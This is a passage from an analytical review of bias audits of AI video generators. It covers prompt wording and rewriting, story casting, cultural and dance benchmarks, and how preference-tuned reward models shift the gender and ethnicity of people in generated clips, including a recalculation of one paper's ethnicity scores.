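For video, *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) presents a method for improving systems that edit a person's age, gender, beard or baldness in an existing clip. Such edits could separate the effect of the person from that of the surroundings, though none of the audits covered so far has used them. Suppose Sora's clips of two groups differ by 0.05 in raw pleasantness score. If editing each clip of the first group to show someone from the second changes the score by only 0.02, then the change of person accounts for 0.02,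 and the remaining 0.03 comes from the clothes, light and movement that Sora supplied. That remainder is still a difference in how the generator portrays the groups, and an audit that held everything but the person constant would miss it.

The editor is the weak point because it can add a confound, for example by brightening the room while changing the face. The auditor would also need to run edits that leave the group unchanged and measure how much the score changes.

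### Thirty scenes checked by eye

The Sora researchers let the scene vary in one small check. They wrote 30 prompts, five for each of six roles: librarian, postal worker, lawyer, airline pilot, Nobel Physics laureate and Nobel Peace laureate. For example, the librarian slides a book back onto a shelf, and the pilot talks to air traffic control. They compared the annotators' gender and race labels with the associations from the grey-background clips.

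The paper reports agreement in over 90% of the videos for the roles associated with European Americans. Only the lawyer and the Physics laureate are in that category, with ten clips between them, so the figure must mean all ten unless it counts individual annotators' labels. The gender results also matched expectations.

Five clips of a role would probably reveal a complete reversal, such as Sora showing White lawyers against a grey background but mostly Black lawyers in courtrooms. They can't show much more about any single role. When all five pilots are men, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of men runs from 48% to 100%, which just includes an equal split.

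The scenes also differ between roles. All six roles share only "eating lunch", with one clip each. Using the same five scenes for every role would have taken no extra work and would have made it possible to compare roles with the scene held roughly constant.

The annotators did not rate pleasantness, so the check also does not test whether the pleasantness gap between White and Black men persists outside a grey studio.

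### How much can one word change?

Holding a scene constant depends on the prompt's wording, and small changes can affect the result. The Sora researchers also tried prompts that included the word "working" and found that the clips became more strongly associated with men, though they give no figures. The word may have produced more men, or it may have added tools and work clothes that CLIP associates with men. Either way, the gender score of a single job depends partly on the template. The correlation with the workforce is less vulnerable, because an equal shift for every job would leave it unchanged.

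Google's developers found that a change as small as replacing "straightly" with "directly" in a prompt shifted the mix of people in VideoPoet's output. They saw this as an opportunity as well as a problem, since some wordings gave a more even mix.

Kolli and colleagues appear to contradict this. They reworded their prompts, substituted different places and activities, and found no significant change in 93.3% of the pairings of a role with a visual label.

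That figure is less reassuring than it looks.

The average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images without a context. At that rate, it would appear in about two of the 180 images each generator made of an occupation, too few for a statistical test to detect most changes. Camera labels were much more common, at 23.5%, and only 64.9% of them passed the same test.

The stronger evidence from Kolli and colleagues is that gender stayed stable for occupations such as dancer and mechanic. An adverb may have little effect on who appears when the job title carries a strong stereotype. Each word could matter more when the prompt describes the person only vaguely. This would fit the earlier audit, in which "a human being" produced almost only men and "someone" produced mostly women. Auditors should therefore test several wordings, especially for prompts without an occupation.

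### The prompt that reaches the generator

In a commercial product, the generator may receive a different prompt from the one the auditor typed. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, Veo has a tool that uses a language model to expand the user's prompt. The tool can add descriptions, camera movements, speech and sound effects, and it is on by default for Veo 2.

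Prompt rewriting undermines both the grey background and the fixed event. If the rewriter turned "a doctor working" into a paragraph about a grey-haired man in a bright clinic, the skew would come from the language model, not the video model. If it wrote a different paragraph for "a nurse working", the two clips would also differ in room, light and camera because of the rewriter. Google doesn't document whether the rewriter adds gender or race, so an auditor has to test for it.

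Google's settings for Veo 2 allow such a test. A user can switch the rewriter off, although Google warns that the clips may then look worse and match the prompt less well. With the rewriter on, the service returns the rewritten text if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. The prompts for faces on grey and the baking example are both short enough. An auditor could run each prompt with the rewriter on and off, save the rewritten versions and count how many name a gender. The clips made with rewriting show what users see by default, and comparing them with the clips made without it would help show where a skew comes from.

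Google's instructions for turning off the prompt rewriter list only Veo 2, so auditors can't assume they can turn it off in later versions. The researchers who tested Sora had access only to a prompt box and couldn't have seen whether their prompts were rewritten. Open models run from their published code, as in the work of Cai and colleagues, avoid this problem unless the auditor adds a rewriter.

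Default filters can also change the sample. According to Google Cloud, Veo's default setting allows only adults to appear in clips, and the service returns fewer clips than requested when it blocks some of the output. The Sora audit's lists of male and female terms include "boy" and "girl", each of which accounts for six of the 30 clips in its set. Repeating that test with Veo's default setting could lose a fifth of the clips from each set.

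## Do audits measure what people do, say and perform?

Most audits of text-to-video generators record who is in a clip but not what that person does. Nadeem and colleagues counted the men and women in their Sora clips. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, annotators labelled only gender and race, even for the detailed scenes, where the prompts specified actions.

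A few projects from 2026 do assess what people do in generated videos. They check who succeeds and fails in short stories, whether people greet, marry or pray as they do in a particular country, and whether a dancer performs the right dance. Their results are harder to interpret than most head counts. When a figure performs a greeting wrongly, the generator may be worse at depicting that culture, or it may be bad at depicting greetings of every kind.

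### Who gets which part in a story

Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, mainly study still images, but they add a case study of 24 clips from Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. Each prompt describes two people and two outcomes without saying which outcome belongs to whom:

- A design agency interviews a 50-year-old and a 22-year-old, and hires the one who seems to have more new ideas.
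- A blind person and a nurse were once roommates. One is now very independent, and the other relies on people a great deal.
- An optometrist and a truck driver help to raise money for their church. One raises a lot, while the other mixes up dates and forgets tasks.

A clip counts as biased if it casts the two people according to the stereotype, counter-biased if it reverses the stereotype, and neutral if it leaves their roles open. Each generator received four versions of each story. Two versions asked for a video of the people and added a note that "one" and "the other" did not follow the order in which the people were mentioned. The other two gave only the story. The two versions in each pair mentioned the people in opposite orders.

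| Stereotype | Veo 3.1, biased clips | Sora 2 Pro, biased clips |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people are more creative | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Blind people rely on others | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Truck drivers are incompetent | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The remaining ten clips were all counter-biased.

Word order explains many of Sora's results. In all six Sora clips made from the story alone, the first person mentioned got the first outcome and the second person got the second. The truck driver failed when the prompt named the optometrist first, and the optometrist failed when it named the truck driver first. A generator that matched people to outcomes in order would produce the same six labels without any stereotype. Veo's casting is harder to explain this way because it stayed the same in all four versions of each story.

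Even for Veo, a case study can't show how often clips are biased. Four biased clips out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. Each stereotype also has only one story, and a different story about a truck driver might produce a different result.

The casting label also leaves out much of what a viewer sees and hears. The truck driver wore a rumpled checked shirt and a baseball cap, while the optometrist wore white clothing and glasses. The creative young person dressed informally, and the blind person had sunglasses and a white cane. In one truck-driver clip, Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the driver failed at his task, which presents his failure as funny.

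The reason a character fails also matters. In still images based on the same story, the truck driver failed because he was confused or struggling, while the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule. Park and colleagues see a similar difference in the videos about dependence. The nurse tended to rely on a supervisor at work, while the blind person needed help making coffee, cooking or walking down the street. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the blind person was more dependent than the nurse in only one of the eight clips. If the other examples come from clips labelled "counter-biased", that label is too coarse, because a clip can show the nurse as the dependent one and still include a blind person who can't make coffee.

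Four of the researchers labelled the still images by hand, with one person per image, after agreeing almost perfectly on a set of 390 images (a Cohen's kappa of 0.98). That figure does not cover the videos. They also wrote notes on how the bias appeared in the images and grouped the notes into themes. They tried Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as an automatic judge, but it matched the human labels on only 69.5% of images from commercial generators. Larger audits of plot will therefore need a lot of human viewing, at least until automatic judges improve.

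Park and colleagues measured rates of bias in still images. They used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, to generate photographs, storyboards and four-panel comics. For the four commercial generators, 25.9% of the photographs were biased. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. They conclude that stories reveal bias that a single picture does not show.

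But counter-biased images also became more common. The table averages the published rates across the four generators and both languages, so its totals differ slightly from the paper's.

| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased, leaving out neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

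A comic shows who did what, so it is rarely neutral. Among the images that weren't neutral, 70% of the photographs followed the stereotype, compared with 54% of the comics. Among all images, a larger share of comics than photographs still followed the stereotype, but a far larger share reversed it too. The videos resembled the comics. Of the 24 videos, 14 followed the stereotype, 10 reversed it and none was neutral.

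### Voices

No known audit covers voices or accents in generated video, although several current generators produce speech. *VABench* (2025) tests generators that produce sound and video together, but it discusses demographic bias only in appearance. On manual inspection, Veo 3 mostly produced people with Caucasian features, while Seedance, from an Asian developer, mostly produced people who looked Asian. The paper gives no counts for either model.

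*VidAudio-Bench* (2026) tests systems that generate sound for silent videos, and an auditor could adapt its check of whether a voice suits the person on screen. A multimodal model estimates the person's apparent gender and age group (child, teenager, adult or senior) from the silent video, estimates the same traits from the voice alone, and compares the two sets of estimates. The model also outputs its confidence.

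Matching voices can pass this check and still follow a stereotype, for example if every generated janitor spoke with a regional accent and every surgeon spoke like a newsreader. To detect this, an auditor would need to keep the voice labels and compare them across roles. With a neutral prompt such as "a doctor and a nurse discuss a patient", the auditor could record who speaks first, how long each person speaks, who gives instructions, and which accent local listeners hear. Several listeners would need to label the accent in each clip, since people from different places may hear the same voice differently.

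### Scoring gestures and ceremonies

Auditors have studied customs more systematically than plots or voices. *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of clips and is based on 981 scenes from an earlier benchmark for still images. The scenes cover greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Each scene has three prompts, making 2,943 in total. One is a short description, one adds visual detail, and one removes the country's name.

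The audits score three aspects of a clip separately: identity (who appears and what they wear), behaviour (gestures and interactions) and context (the setting). A clip of an Indian greeting could show suitable people in a suitable room but still fail on behaviour because they shake hands instead of joining their palms in a namaste.

The scoring takes three steps:

1. A language model writes yes-or-no questions about each scene, with the expected details spelled out. A question about pouring a drink might ask whether the vessel starts low, rises and comes down again without breaking the stream.
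2. A language model checks whether the customs in the questions are real, which left 8,811 of 9,288 questions.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, watches the clip and answers. "Yes" always means that the clip is faithful, so the score is the percentage of "yes" answers, averaged over the three aspects.

Two open generators, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2, made clips for every prompt. Veo 3.1 Fast made only 288 clips because of its cost. The table gives the scores for the detailed prompts. Wan's behaviour score is calculated from its overall average. VideoScore is a separate automatic measure of general video quality, shown here for the clips that people also ranked.

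| Generator | Identity | Behaviour | Context | Overall | VideoScore | Average human rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| LTX-2 | 45.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 3.36 | 2.39 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 2.78 | 1.66 |

Rani and colleagues call behaviour the most persistent failure. No generator scored above 52.1% on it. Adding detail to the prompt raised behaviour scores by about 16 points and context scores by 18 to 26 points.

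The study's own scores are at least as bad for identity as for behaviour. No generator scored above 51.3% on identity, which was the weakest aspect for both LTX-2 and Veo. Extra detail also improved Veo's identity scores less than its behaviour scores. A safer conclusion is that these generators get the setting right more often than the people in it or what those people do.

Some of the behaviour questions were also doubtful. For an Indian woman leading a business meeting, one question asked whether her open-palmed gestures started at the elbows and kept time with her speech. A generator can lose points on such a question without getting any custom wrong. Raters living in the countries concerned judged 84.2% of the context questions relevant, but only 69.0% of the behaviour questions. Japanese raters judged 44.4% of the behaviour questions relevant.

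The raters were 45 residents of nine of the ten countries (all but Iran). Each watched three sets of three clips and ranked them by cultural faithfulness, ignoring the sound. They ranked Veo first and LTX-2 last, although LTX-2 had the highest VideoScore.

The overall CultureScore did not predict the raters' ranking either, since it put their favourite, Veo, last. The behaviour scores alone reproduce their order of Veo, Wan and LTX-2. With three generators, this match could easily be luck, but behaviour was also the only aspect whose scores had a statistically significant correlation with the human judgments, perhaps because viewers notice wrong gestures sooner than wrong decor.

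Agreement among the raters was moderate. On whether a question was relevant, their Gwet's AC1 score was about 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they picked the clips that satisfied a question, two raters' choices overlapped by 63% on average. Answers from a second automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched Qwen3-VL's about 82% of the time.

### Seven generators, with sound

*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer prompts but more generators and more human ratings. Its 1,000 prompts cover 12 countries. Of these prompts, 272 describe people using objects such as food or clothing, 386 describe social practices and performances, and 342 describe rituals and ceremonies. For each country, three local people rated 98 clips on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to values from 0 to 1.

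| Generator | Cultural alignment | Action matches prompt | Cultural sound | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | no sound | 0.49 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | no sound | 0.61 |
| Wan-2.2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | no sound | 0.64 |
| Kling-3.0 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

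Cultural alignment means that the particular object, gesture or ceremony in the prompt appears correctly. A newer version of LTX again scores lowest on this measure. But visual quality and cultural alignment mostly rise together here, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The opposite pattern in *CultureScore* is probably due more to VideoScore and the sample of three generators than to any general conflict between visual quality and cultural alignment.

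Han and colleagues conclude that generators follow prompts well but miss cultural details. The human scores support this for the presence of the people in the prompt, which averaged 0.65, but not for their actions, which averaged 0.58, close to the 0.56 for cultural alignment. The action and cultural scores also overlap, because a rater who sees the wrong greeting may lower both. The ratings therefore can't show whether a generator hasn't learned the greeting or can't animate it.

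The sound score applies to scenes such as weddings, concerts, dances and religious services, where music or chanting should suit the culture. All three commercial generators scored lower on sound than on cultural alignment. Human raters also agreed less about sound, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 between raters, compared with 0.69 for alignment. Scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best automatic judge, had a correlation with human scores of 0.43 on sound and 0.63 on alignment.

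*When Cultures Move* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, includes prompts that mix cultures within one clip. Each of its 243 prompts combines a person, an action and a place, drawn from China, the United States and Romania. In 81 prompts all three come from the same country, and in the other 162 each comes from a different country, as in "an American person eating dumplings at Bran Castle". The open generator CogVideoX-5B made 972 clips, one from each original prompt and one from each of its three rewritten versions.

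The mixed scenes scored about 4% to 6% lower than the others on cultural relevance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the clips made from the original prompts, the place averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the person 2.08. The person's score may be low partly because CogVideoX often showed people from behind.

A third of the actions are dances, including tap dance and the Romanian hora, but neither score measures dancing. One score averages CLIP similarity over five frames, and the other comes from Gemini, which was given only the middle frame. A video of a dancer frozen in a plausible pose could do well on both. Li and colleagues used no human raters, who could have checked the steps.

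### A test of nine dances

Reporters at The Markup checked the dance steps in generated videos for *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026). They wrote nine prompts and gave each one once to Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. The prompts asked for the Macarena, the mashed potato, the chicken dance, the sprinkler, two TikTok dances (the Apple and the Renegade), an exercise from the Horton school of modern dance, a folklórico dance from Jalisco in Mexico, and the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians in California. Each prompt asked for one dancer, and most specified a still camera.

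One reviewer, with help from a second when necessary, gave each clip a pass or a fail on six points:

- Does the person dance at all?
- Is it the dance in the prompt?
- Does the person's appearance stay the same?
- Could a human body move that way?
- Does the setting match?
- Does the camera match?

Dancers familiar with the cultural dances judged those clips, while the reporters compared the popular dances with videos on YouTube.

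Of the 36 clips, 35 showed someone dancing, but none showed the dance in the prompt. The remaining clip, from Kling, showed the lower half of a person doing side lunges. Eleven clips had faults such as clothes that suddenly changed or limbs that melted and re-formed. Step-by-step instructions for the dances did not make the clips more accurate.

The dancers' comments describe the failures better than the pass marks do. In The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), Emily Clarke, a tribal member who has done bird dancing since she was seven, said the clips had skirts with ribbons but the songs and movements were "completely off". Nadia Arambula, who teaches folklórico, found no proper footwork, posture or skirt movement. The choreographer Emma Andre called Veo's Horton clip "staggeringly lifelike", though it too lacked the requested movement. In all three cases, the look of the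 dance was at least partly right and the movement was wrong, which fits the higher context scores in *CultureScore*.

The reporters ran the test in late 2025. They had seen more impossible limbs and inconsistencies in a similar test a year earlier, so the result may not hold for newer versions.

### Bias or weakness at movement?

The four generators that failed at the bird dance also failed at the Macarena, a very familiar dance, so the bird dance result alone doesn't show bias against Native American culture. The generators could be bad at dances in general. To show bias, an auditor has to find that generators do worse on less familiar cultures than on familiar ones, by more than any difference in the general quality of the clips.

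The comparison can be written as a difference between two gaps:

excess gap = (C₁ − C₂) − (G₁ − G₂)

C is the percentage of clips that get the cultural detail right, and G is the percentage in which bodies move realistically. Subscript 1 marks a familiar culture and 2 a less familiar one. Suppose the steps are right in 60% of waltz clips and 20% of hora clips, while bodies move realistically in 80% and 70%. The excess gap is (60 − 20) − (80 − 70), or 30 points. A gap near zero would point to general weakness, and a large positive gap would suggest that the generator has learned less about the second culture.

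The Markup's test can't distinguish the two explanations, because every dance scored zero. With four clips per dance, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%, so the generators could be much better at the Macarena than at the bird dance and still score zero on both. Pass-or-fail marking also hides near misses. The judges differed in expertise, and a dancer with decades of practice will probably notice more errors than a reporter working from a YouTube clip.

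*CultureVidBench* has the best evidence of bias. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all seven generators, general quality and prompt-following were fairly even across the 12 countries, but cultural scores varied much more. They were high for the United States and lower for Ethiopia, Malaysia and Nigeria, even with the commercial generators. The excess gap would detect this pattern.

I find this fairly convincing, with two reservations. Gemini may recognize American customs more reliably than Ethiopian ones, which could distort its scores in either direction. The customs also differ in how hard they are to animate. One Ethiopian prompt requires a person to pinch the fingers together while making the sign of the cross, and fingers are hard to animate. A fairer test would compare customs that need similar movements, such as two hand gestures or two bows.

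*CultureScore* compares the same scene with and without the name of its country, so any special difficulty in the scene largely cancels out. For LTX-2, removing the name lowered scores by 11.9 points for Iranian scenes and 8.9 for Chinese ones, but by only 1.6 for Canadian and 1.3 for Chilean ones. LTX-2's defaults apparently suit Canada better than Iran, although scenes that scored poorly to begin with also could not fall as far.

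Rani and colleagues say that generators rely heavily on country names. They base this on drops of 23 to 36 points for LTX-2, but those drops are measured from the detailed prompt to the prompt without a country name, so most of the loss comes from removing the detail. Removing the name from the short prompt lowered LTX-2's score by an average of 6.3 points and Veo's by 4.7.

The scores don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western countries. Wan 2.2 averaged 56.8% overall but scored 49.1% for Poland, slightly below its 50.7% for Iran.

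The kind of error can also help distinguish bias from a general weakness. When asked for the Japanese board game shogi, HunyuanVideo-1.5 produced a scene resembling chess. It replaced a less familiar game with a more familiar one, whereas a generator that was merely bad at board games might have produced a jumble of pieces. An auditor could test whether the swap happens in both directions by also asking for chess and counting how often shogi appears. If it only goes one way, weakness at movement is a poor explanation.

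A weak generator can also appear less biased than it is. In the study by Park and colleagues, two open image generators, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time. They looked almost free of stereotypes because they seldom showed the people and events in the prompt. Similarly, a video generator that can't show anyone failing at a task will never show the truck driver failing at it. Its bias score may therefore get worse as its clips get better, even if the model has no new stereotypes.

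For the same reason, the dance test is worth repeating as generators improve. A version with many clips per dance, in which dancers score footwork, posture and timing separately for both the Macarena and the bird dance, could show which dances a generator learns first. The general score could come from a benchmark such as *HumanScore*, by Fang, Xiang and colleagues, which tests for movements that violate the mechanics of the human body, whatever the dance.

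## Does tuning on human preferences change who appears?

Developers often use preference tuning to make a generator's clips sharper and closer to the prompt. They train the generator further to produce outputs that score highly with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two pictures or videos people would choose. If the people whose choices trained the reward model tended to pick pictures of men, or of young women, the generator may learn the same preference.

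Cai and colleagues followed this chain from the human choices to the finished clips. In their experiments, tuning greatly changed the balance of men and women, and the direction depended on the reward model. They also report large changes in ethnicity, but most of these come from how they calculated the scores.

### From a choice between pictures to a tuned generator

Preference tuning starts with people who look at pictures made from the same prompt and pick the one they like better. A developer then trains a reward model, r, to give the chosen picture the higher score. For *MJ-VIDEO*, a reward model that scores whole clips, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a common rule for turning two scores into a probability:

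P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the model gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

The developer then uses the scores to train the generator. Cai and colleagues did this with VCM-VC2, a faster model that learned to reproduce the output of VideoCrafter-2. At each of 200 training steps, the reward model scored frames from a generated clip, and the training reduced this quantity:

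loss = ordinary training loss − β × reward

The weight β was 1. The reward models score individual frames as still images, so they don't measure movement. Their scores also don't separate the quality of a picture from the person in it. If frames of men score higher for "a person is baking cookies", training pushes the generator towards men in the same way that it pushes it towards sharper frames.

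### Whom did the annotators choose?

Cai and colleagues examined two public collections of human choices, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They kept pictures of people doing one of their 42 activities, which left 28,783 comparisons from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic. For gender, they used pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. Annotators chose the man more often for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs in HPDv2, and the woman more often for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

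Neither count is strong evidence of a general preference. If annotators had no preference and each activity tilted either way by chance, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Pooling all the man–woman pairs in each collection would be a more sensitive test.

White people made up 43.3% of the HPDv2 sample and 40.1% of the Pick-a-Pic sample. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for White people, but the image generators that supplied the pictures may have produced many White people. To show a preference, the share would have to be higher among chosen pictures than among rejected ones. The gender comparison avoids this problem because every pair contains one man and one woman.

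### What do the reward models score highly?

Cai and colleagues next tested the reward models. They used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnic group and gender. Each reward model then scored the pictures against a prompt that left out the gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". After putting the scores on a common scale, they subtracted the average for pictures of women from the average for pictures of men.

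They tested CLIP and three reward models that started from it. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, the same direction as the tilt in its training data. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored women 0.12 higher. HPSv2.1, whose developers have not released its training data, scored women 0.10 higher.

CLIP already scored women 0.07 higher before any training on preferences, and chance could easily explain how PickScore (p = 0.41) and HPSv2.1 (p = 0.62) differ from CLIP. The evidence that reward models learn a gender preference from their data therefore comes only from HPSv2.0.

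Cai and colleagues also conclude that the reward models amplify the imbalances in the datasets, but their results for White people don't support this. All three reward models rated pictures of White people slightly less favourably, relative to other groups, than CLIP did.

### One generator, five reward models

To see how tuning changes the clips, Cai and colleagues tuned VCM-VC2 separately with HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. They also built two reward models with a deliberate gender preference, using 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures. Each pair matched a picture of a man with one of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same activity. They always labeled the man's picture as preferred in one training set and the woman's in the other, and added about 540,000 pairs of pictures without faces to both sets.

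The gender scores below come from clips whose prompts named an ethnic group but no gender. A score of 1 means everyone is a man, and 0 means an even split.

| Reward model used for tuning | Men's score minus women's, in standard deviations | Gender score of the clips | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| Man-preferring | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
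| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Woman-preferring | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

In all five cases, tuning led to more men when the reward model scored men higher and fewer when it scored women higher. None of the five produced a majority of women, although Cai and colleagues describe the output after tuning with HPSv2.1 and PickScore as shifting towards "more balanced or woman-preferred".

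Reward models with stronger gender preferences did not always change the gender balance more. HPSv2.1 had almost no average gender preference, yet tuning on it reduced the share of men more than tuning on a reward model trained to score women higher in every pair. One reason may be that tuning keeps pushing towards higher scores for as long as it runs, so a small scoring advantage can have a large effect. Preferences measured on the FLUX pictures may also poorly predict how the reward models score frames from a different generator.

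The ordinary training that ran alongside the reward could also have contributed to the fall in the share of men. It used clips from WebVid-10M, a large video collection in which women slightly outnumber men across the 42 activities. This training can't explain the whole pattern, because it also accompanied HPSv2.0 and the man-preferring model. A run with the reward switched off would show how much it contributed.

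### Correcting a skew with the opposite preference

Cai and colleagues present the woman-preferring model as a way to correct a generator that shows too many men. It partly worked, cutting the share of men from 90% to 65%, but the result varied by group. After tuning, men made up about 55% of the people in clips from prompts for East Asian people and 70% in those for Black people. Sleeping, stretching and reading were the activities most sensitive to both deliberately skewed reward models.

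They did not train a gender-neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing lean towards men. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because HPSv2.1 was close to neutral on average and had the largest corrective effect. A neutral model would also have been the most useful comparison, because it would show how much of the change comes from preference tuning in general. They suggest mixing man-preferring and woman-preferring pairs to find the most balanced generator, but report no such mixtures.

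Cai and colleagues point out that someone could use the same technique to deliberately exclude a group from generated video. With the man-preferring model, they had already raised the share of men to 98%. They recommend consulting the communities concerned before choosing a target.

Researchers can also correct a reward model directly. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) estimated how strongly reward scores depend on the attractiveness of a face and adjusted the scores to reduce this dependence (*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*). For one pairing of reward model and image generator, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. An auditor could try the same adjustment with perceived gender, though nobody appears to have tuned a video generator on scores adjusted this way.

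### Two published generators and a contradiction

Cai and colleagues also took two generators that other researchers had tuned and compared each with its original model. InstructVideo is ModelScope tuned with HPSv2.0, and T2V-Turbo is VideoCrafter-2 tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models that score how well a clip matches its text.

| Generator | Gender score before | Gender score after | Share of men | p-value |
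|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope → InstructVideo | 0.48 | 0.53 | 74% → 76% | 0.11 |
| VideoCrafter-2 → T2V-Turbo | 0.76 | 0.83 | 88% → 92% | 0.009 |

The generators already showed mostly men before tuning. Women slightly outnumber men in the video dataset WebVid-10M, so Cai and colleagues suspect that the bias towards men came from the image generators the video models were built on.

They take the comparison as evidence that tuning makes the gender skew worse. The change for InstructVideo is small enough to be due to chance. The change for T2V-Turbo is clearer, but it contradicts the later experiment, in which tuning with HPSv2.1 alone reduced the share of men to 61%. T2V-Turbo also used HPSv2.1, and its share of men was 92%.

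The two extra scoring models may have cancelled the effect of HPSv2.1, or the amount of tuning may have differed. Part of the increase may also come from something other than preference tuning, because VCM-VC2, the faster copy of VideoCrafter-2, scored 0.80 before anyone tuned it with a reward model. Cai and colleagues conclude that tuned generators largely inherit the bias of their reward models. T2V-Turbo is a clear exception, so a developer can't predict the outcome from which reward model was used and has to count the people in the tuned generator's clips.

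### The ethnicity scores, recalculated

To measure ethnicity, Cai and colleagues used the 420 neutral-prompt clips from each generator. Their reported deviations from an equal share for the tuned generators have the problem described earlier for T2V-Turbo. Some are far below −0.143, the minimum possible with seven groups, and the lowest is −0.429.

The scores in each row add up to zero only if the equal share is one divided by the number of groups that appeared, not one seventh. The untuned generator showed four groups, so its equal share is 1/4. After tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared, so the equal share is 1/2. Adding these shares back to the scores gives whole numbers of clips that sum to 420. Using one seventh instead would give the untuned generator an impossible count of −40 clips of Black people.

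| Reward model used for tuning | Published deviation, White | White | Middle Eastern | Black, East Asian or Latino | White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 374 | 34 | 12 | 89.0% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.367 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 86.7% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.429 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 92.9% |
| PickScore | 0.683 | 371 | 36 | 13 | 88.3% |

Tuning with HPSv2.1 raised the recalculated share of White people from 89.0% to 92.9%, even though the published score for their overrepresentation fell from 0.641 to 0.429. With PickScore, the share fell slightly while the published score rose. HPSv2.0 lowered the White share by about two points, while the published scores imply a drop of 27.

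Five clips showed Black people before tuning with HPSv2.1 and none did afterwards, yet Cai and colleagues also say that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for Black people. The table has no score for a group that no longer appears in any clips, and the missing score is easy to mistake for an improvement.

This recalculation uses only the published figures, and the original labels could confirm or refute it, but there is good evidence for it. The paper, which Cai and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026, has a second table with different deviations for the same generators. Each row in that table also adds up to zero over the groups listed, and the recalculated White shares are within 0.3 points of those above. The diversity index, which does not depend on the number of groups, also fell most after tuning with HPSv2.1, from 0.143 to 0.098.

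The significance tests in the second table have the same fault. They give a p-value below 0.001 for the 0.32 fall in White overrepresentation after tuning with HPSv2.0. But 0.30 of that fall comes from the equal share changing from one fifth to one half, which lowers every activity's score by the same amount.

Cai and colleagues misplace another figure when they write that HPSv2.1 significantly reduced Latino representation, with a deviation of −0.4352. That number is the change in the gender score for prompts about Latino people, from 0.809 to 0.374. The second table implies that there were two clips of Latino people before tuning and one afterwards, which is too few to show a change in representation.

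Even the rise after tuning with HPSv2.1 is borderline, since chance would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time if the 420 clips were independent. In the recalculated figures, almost nine in ten of the people generated were White before tuning, and about the same share were afterward. The White share also changed little for ModelScope, where it went from 97% to 98%, and for VideoCrafter-2, as noted earlier.

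### Are steadier stereotypes worse?

Tuning also made the labels within each clip more consistent. Cai and colleagues measure this with the stability score described earlier, which they call temporal attribute stability. It is the share of a clip's 16 sampled frames that match the clip's final label.

| Reward model used for tuning | Average stability, gender | Perfectly stable, gender | Average stability, ethnicity | Perfectly stable, ethnicity |
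|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | 98.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

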